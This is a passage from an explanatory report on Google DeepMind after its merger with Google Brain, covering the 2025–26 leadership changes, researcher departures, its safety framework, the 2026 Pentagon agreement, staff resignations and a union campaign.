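Putting everything into one project also left Google without a second laboratory that had its own large model and priorities. Such a laboratory might have given coding more weight when Google underrated it in 2025. An engineer told Nolan that months pass before anyone notices a mistake like this, and that correcting it then "becomes political".

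## What became of the new leadership and the promise of responsible development?

Some people who knew the two laboratories well expected the merger to go badly. The Verge quoted a DeepMind researcher's joke that DeepMind might be "the only company to ever be acquired by Google twice". Brian Kihoon Lee, the former Brain researcher, predicted in his essay on Modern Descartes that both laboratories would lose. He expected Google to cancel and combine projects, cut middle managers and lose researchers. He thought the clash between DeepMind's top-down culture and Brain's bottom-up one would wipe out any gain in efficiency.

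Lee also called the merger "probably a prelude to a greater restructuring", which followed within a year. He was probably wrong about efficiency, at least at first, since the merged unit released Gemini 1.0 in under eight months. His prediction about departures is harder to judge, because many researchers left but the merger was only one of their reasons.

### Who left, and why

The culture clash Lee predicted is clearest in publishing. He argued that Brain had published so freely partly because Google gained from progress anywhere in the field, as few other companies had the computers and customers to exploit it. Once Microsoft allied with OpenAI, a rival could exploit the same research, and Lee thought this reason for openness almost certainly no longer applied. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can fool or exploit machine learning systems, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in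 March 2025. Willison (2025) wrote that Carlini left partly because he was frustrated by the difficulty of publishing his research after the merger. DeepMind's researchers had complained about the same thing before 2023.

The departures of 2026 had less to do with the merger. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, moved to Anthropic, as did his AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel. Employees told Nolan that rivals were poaching aggressively, that people were frustrated at being behind, and that some hoped to get rich by joining a laboratory before it went public. Google paid some staff large bonuses to stay. A spokesperson told her that talent moves regularly between technology companies. This is true, and Brain was already losing people before the merger.

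### A larger unit, a less powerful chief executive

In April 2024, Pichai moved the Google Research teams that built models into Google DeepMind. He explained in a note to employees, *Building for our AI future*, that this would concentrate the work that needed the most computing power in one place and give the product divisions a single point of contact when they wanted a model. Google Research, now led by Yossi Matias under Manyika, kept computing systems, basic work on machine learning and algorithms, and applied science.

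Hassabis gained people and responsibilities a year after the merger. The next big change came in June 2025, when Pichai made Hassabis's deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, a new senior vice president's post reporting directly to Pichai. According to *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* (Albergotti, 2025), Kavukcuoglu's task was to get Gemini models into Google's products faster. He also remained Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, presumably still answering to Hassabis in that job, and moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

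This gave Pichai a direct line to the person in charge of the unit's technology. One engineer told Nolan that the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis before he stepped down. Kavukcuoglu's appointment is the clearest public example, and Pichai made it when Gemini was doing well.

### The changes of 5 August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took charge of the unit, including Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. He served as a senior vice president under Pichai, and nobody took the title of chief executive.

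In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a way for Hassabis to concentrate on larger questions. Hassabis told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he had decided to hand over daily operations to help influence what came next. Pichai wrote that the two had long discussed such a role and that Hassabis was already spending much of his time on outside engagements. Neither mentioned Lila Ibrahim, who moved from operations to chief AI readiness officer in 2026. They also announced no change for Eli Collins or Zoubin Ghahramani, the other two executives from Google's side of the merger whom Hassabis had named in 2023.

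Most journalists reported the news alongside Google's problems. Axios' *AI+* (2026) listed the delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, the loss of top researchers and the protests over a military contract, but noted that Google did not attribute the change to delays. Alphabet's shares fell by 4 to 5 percent.

The Information took a calmer view. Its columnist Martin Peers wrote that the news "doesn't mean much" because Kavukcuoglu had really been running the unit day to day, with Hassabis as its public face and scientific visionary. Hassabis's message to staff supports this, as he assured them that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, "as they have been for a while".

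If Kavukcuoglu was already running Gemini, it is hard to blame its delays on Hassabis alone or to expect the new arrangement to end them. The delays may still explain why Pichai acted in August, but not the whole shift, which had begun by June 2025, well before Google missed its first deadline for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

Peers understates the formal change, though. As chief executive, Hassabis could give orders on Gemini, even if he seldom did, whereas he and Pichai describe his job as chair as advising the people who give them. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Mountain View and that the unit was losing some of its independence. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the unit would keep separate leadership and research autonomy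 under Kavukcuoglu.

Some observers thought closer control might help. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler argued that the shake-up could turn out well if Google most urgently needed to make products from its AI, because Hassabis had always been more interested in research beyond language models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between the end of September and mid-November, which fits that argument. But Hassabis had mentioned Gemini 4 in his farewell message, so work on it began before Kavukcuoglu took over.

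### Dean and Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years, on the same day that Hassabis changed jobs. Google told Axios that the two moves were not connected. Dean founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company aims to automate research with AI systems that would propose an experiment, run it, evaluate the result and use it to choose the next one, repeating the cycle thousands of times.

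Gemini lost all three of its co-leads within about two months. Dean and Vinyals had led the project's technical work from the beginning, and Noam Shazeer, the third co-lead, had gone to OpenAI in June. The Information reported gossip inside Google that Dean had become less central to Gemini, which, if true, would have made his departure less damaging. Pichai named no new chief scientist for Google, although Hassabis has a similar title at Alphabet.

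Alphabet was a founding investor in Dean's group, Discovery Loop, and Google agreed to supply computing power for at least the first year, according to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend*. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' returns. Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company left room for decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

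By December, Discovery Loop had 43 staff and had raised $1.2 billion, some of it from Alphabet. Dean wrote in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and that its people were at least ten times as productive as those he had seen elsewhere. He didn't explain the basis for that comparison. Google now has a stake in work that its chief scientist might otherwise have done inside the company.

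### What happened to the safety team?

Google DeepMind kept a safety team after the merger, despite the fears of the commenter on *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*. Alex Turner, a research scientist, worked on that team for more than two years before resigning in June 2026, so the team had not simply been absorbed into product work.

In May 2024 Google DeepMind also published its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines the capability levels at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The company committed to testing its models for early signs of these capabilities and preparing safeguards. Pichai and Hassabis had included no such procedure in their announcement. The framework was much more specific than a promise to be "responsible", although the company wrote the rules itself and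 can revise them.

Pichai had left "responsible AI" with Google Research in 2023. In the April 2024 reorganisation he moved those teams to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. This could help them catch problems earlier, but it also put them in the unit under the most pressure to release models quickly. Other responsibility teams had recently gone to Google's central Trust and Safety group. Pichai also promised standard requirements for launching AI features and more "red team" testing, in which staff deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

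In February 2025, Google removed two commitments that had been in its AI principles since 2018, one ruling out weapons and the other ruling out surveillance that violated international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new version. IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* reports that the post cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as the reason. Hassabis, Shane Legg, Dean and DeepMind had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, so this was a striking change for the unit's leaders as well as for Google.

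### The Pentagon agreement

On 27 April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its AI models on classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose". OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a supply chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products.

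About 600 Google employees, many of them from Google DeepMind, had urged Pichai to reject classified work. They argued that Google could not know how the military was using its models on secret networks, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

The contract does mention the uses that worried them. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes it as saying the models "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons without proper human control. However, the contract denies Google any right to veto the government's lawful decisions. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not", unlike "shall not", creates no enforceable obligation. He added that the contract appeared to require Google to remove technical safeguards that interfered with a lawful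 use.

That last term affects the unit's safety work. Google DeepMind's researchers can train Gemini to refuse certain requests, but Google may then have to weaken those refusals for a customer whose use of the model it can't observe.

Google defended the agreement and conceded little. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the company told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so. A spokesperson said that Google remained committed to the position that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, according to CNET's *Google Moves Forward With Pentagon AI Deal Despite Employee Pushback*. Employees learned of the signing from the news. The closest thing to an internal announcement was a note in a routine newsletter in which Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs,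 supported the "consensus" on lawful use of AI but did not mention a deal.

Google turned down some military work. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* recounts that in February the company had dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. So Google's reviewers could stop a project when its use as a weapon was obvious. They have much less to review when a general-purpose model runs on a classified network, because the military decides later what to do with it.

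### Who decided?

Turner's account of trying to stop the agreement is the most detailed evidence of how little influence the unit's researchers had. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes collecting about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean, who he thought was too valuable for Pichai to ignore. In March, Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that signatures like his made some American officials more wary of relying on Google, so the protest had some effect on the negotiations.

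Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a body to review sensitive contracts. Google's chief scientist would appoint its seven members, two of them from the cloud business, and they could delay a contract for up to ten days. Pichai could still overrule them, but the company would have to disclose any such decision to its AI staff in a yearly report. Turner suggested over lunch that Dean lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea.

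On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred Turner to their subordinates, who liked the proposal but expected an answer to take months. Google signed the agreement less than four weeks after Hassabis received the proposal.

Turner is a campaigner describing his own defeat, and he could not know what Dean or Hassabis said to Pichai in private. His account shows that a proposal from the safety team failed, but not that Hassabis tried and failed to block the agreement. Hassabis may well have supported the agreement. According to Turner, Hassabis told staff that Google's principles had not changed and argued that the company needed to work with democratic governments. He had also lost faith in the kind of independent structure that DeepMind sought until 2021, saying that a governance board would probably fail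 to "do the right thing" under real pressure, and he preferred to have influence from inside the company.

That influence had no obvious effect here. Google accepted terms that Turner and several outside experts considered weaker than OpenAI's, whether Hassabis agreed with the contract or was overruled. The unit had no separate power to withhold Gemini.

Turner resigned over the agreement. So did René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, who complained that nobody was debating it inside the company, according to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026). Turner acknowledged that no public information linked Dean's departure to the Pentagon, although Dean's 2018 pledge might suggest a connection. Dean told Wired that the idea for his company had come together only in the preceding weeks, GeekWire reported.

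In 2018 a petition and several resignations persuaded Google not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Employees had less leverage in 2026. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Pichai had also told employees in the April 2024 note that "this is a business" and no place to "debate politics". In 2023 The Verge had asked whether power lay with Google's leaders or with researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. Many of those researchers did leave, but that did not let them set the company's policy.

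### The union campaign

Some of the London staff launched a campaign to unionise in May 2026, a week after the Pentagon agreement. Their union would be the first at a leading AI laboratory, according to Nolan (2026) in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service for workplace disputes.

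The talks did not settle the matter, and on 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. A union official said management had treated the staff's demands as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to employees on both sides and "acted in good faith from the outset", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report.

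The organisers want employees to be able to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology for automated killing or surveillance. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote on 1 December that the vote would happen soon and that the union would represent about 1,200 people. Even a clear victory might not give employees the right to refuse work, because an employer normally has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays when a British union wins recognition through this procedure. Google could still decline to negotiate about which projects its researchers must work on.
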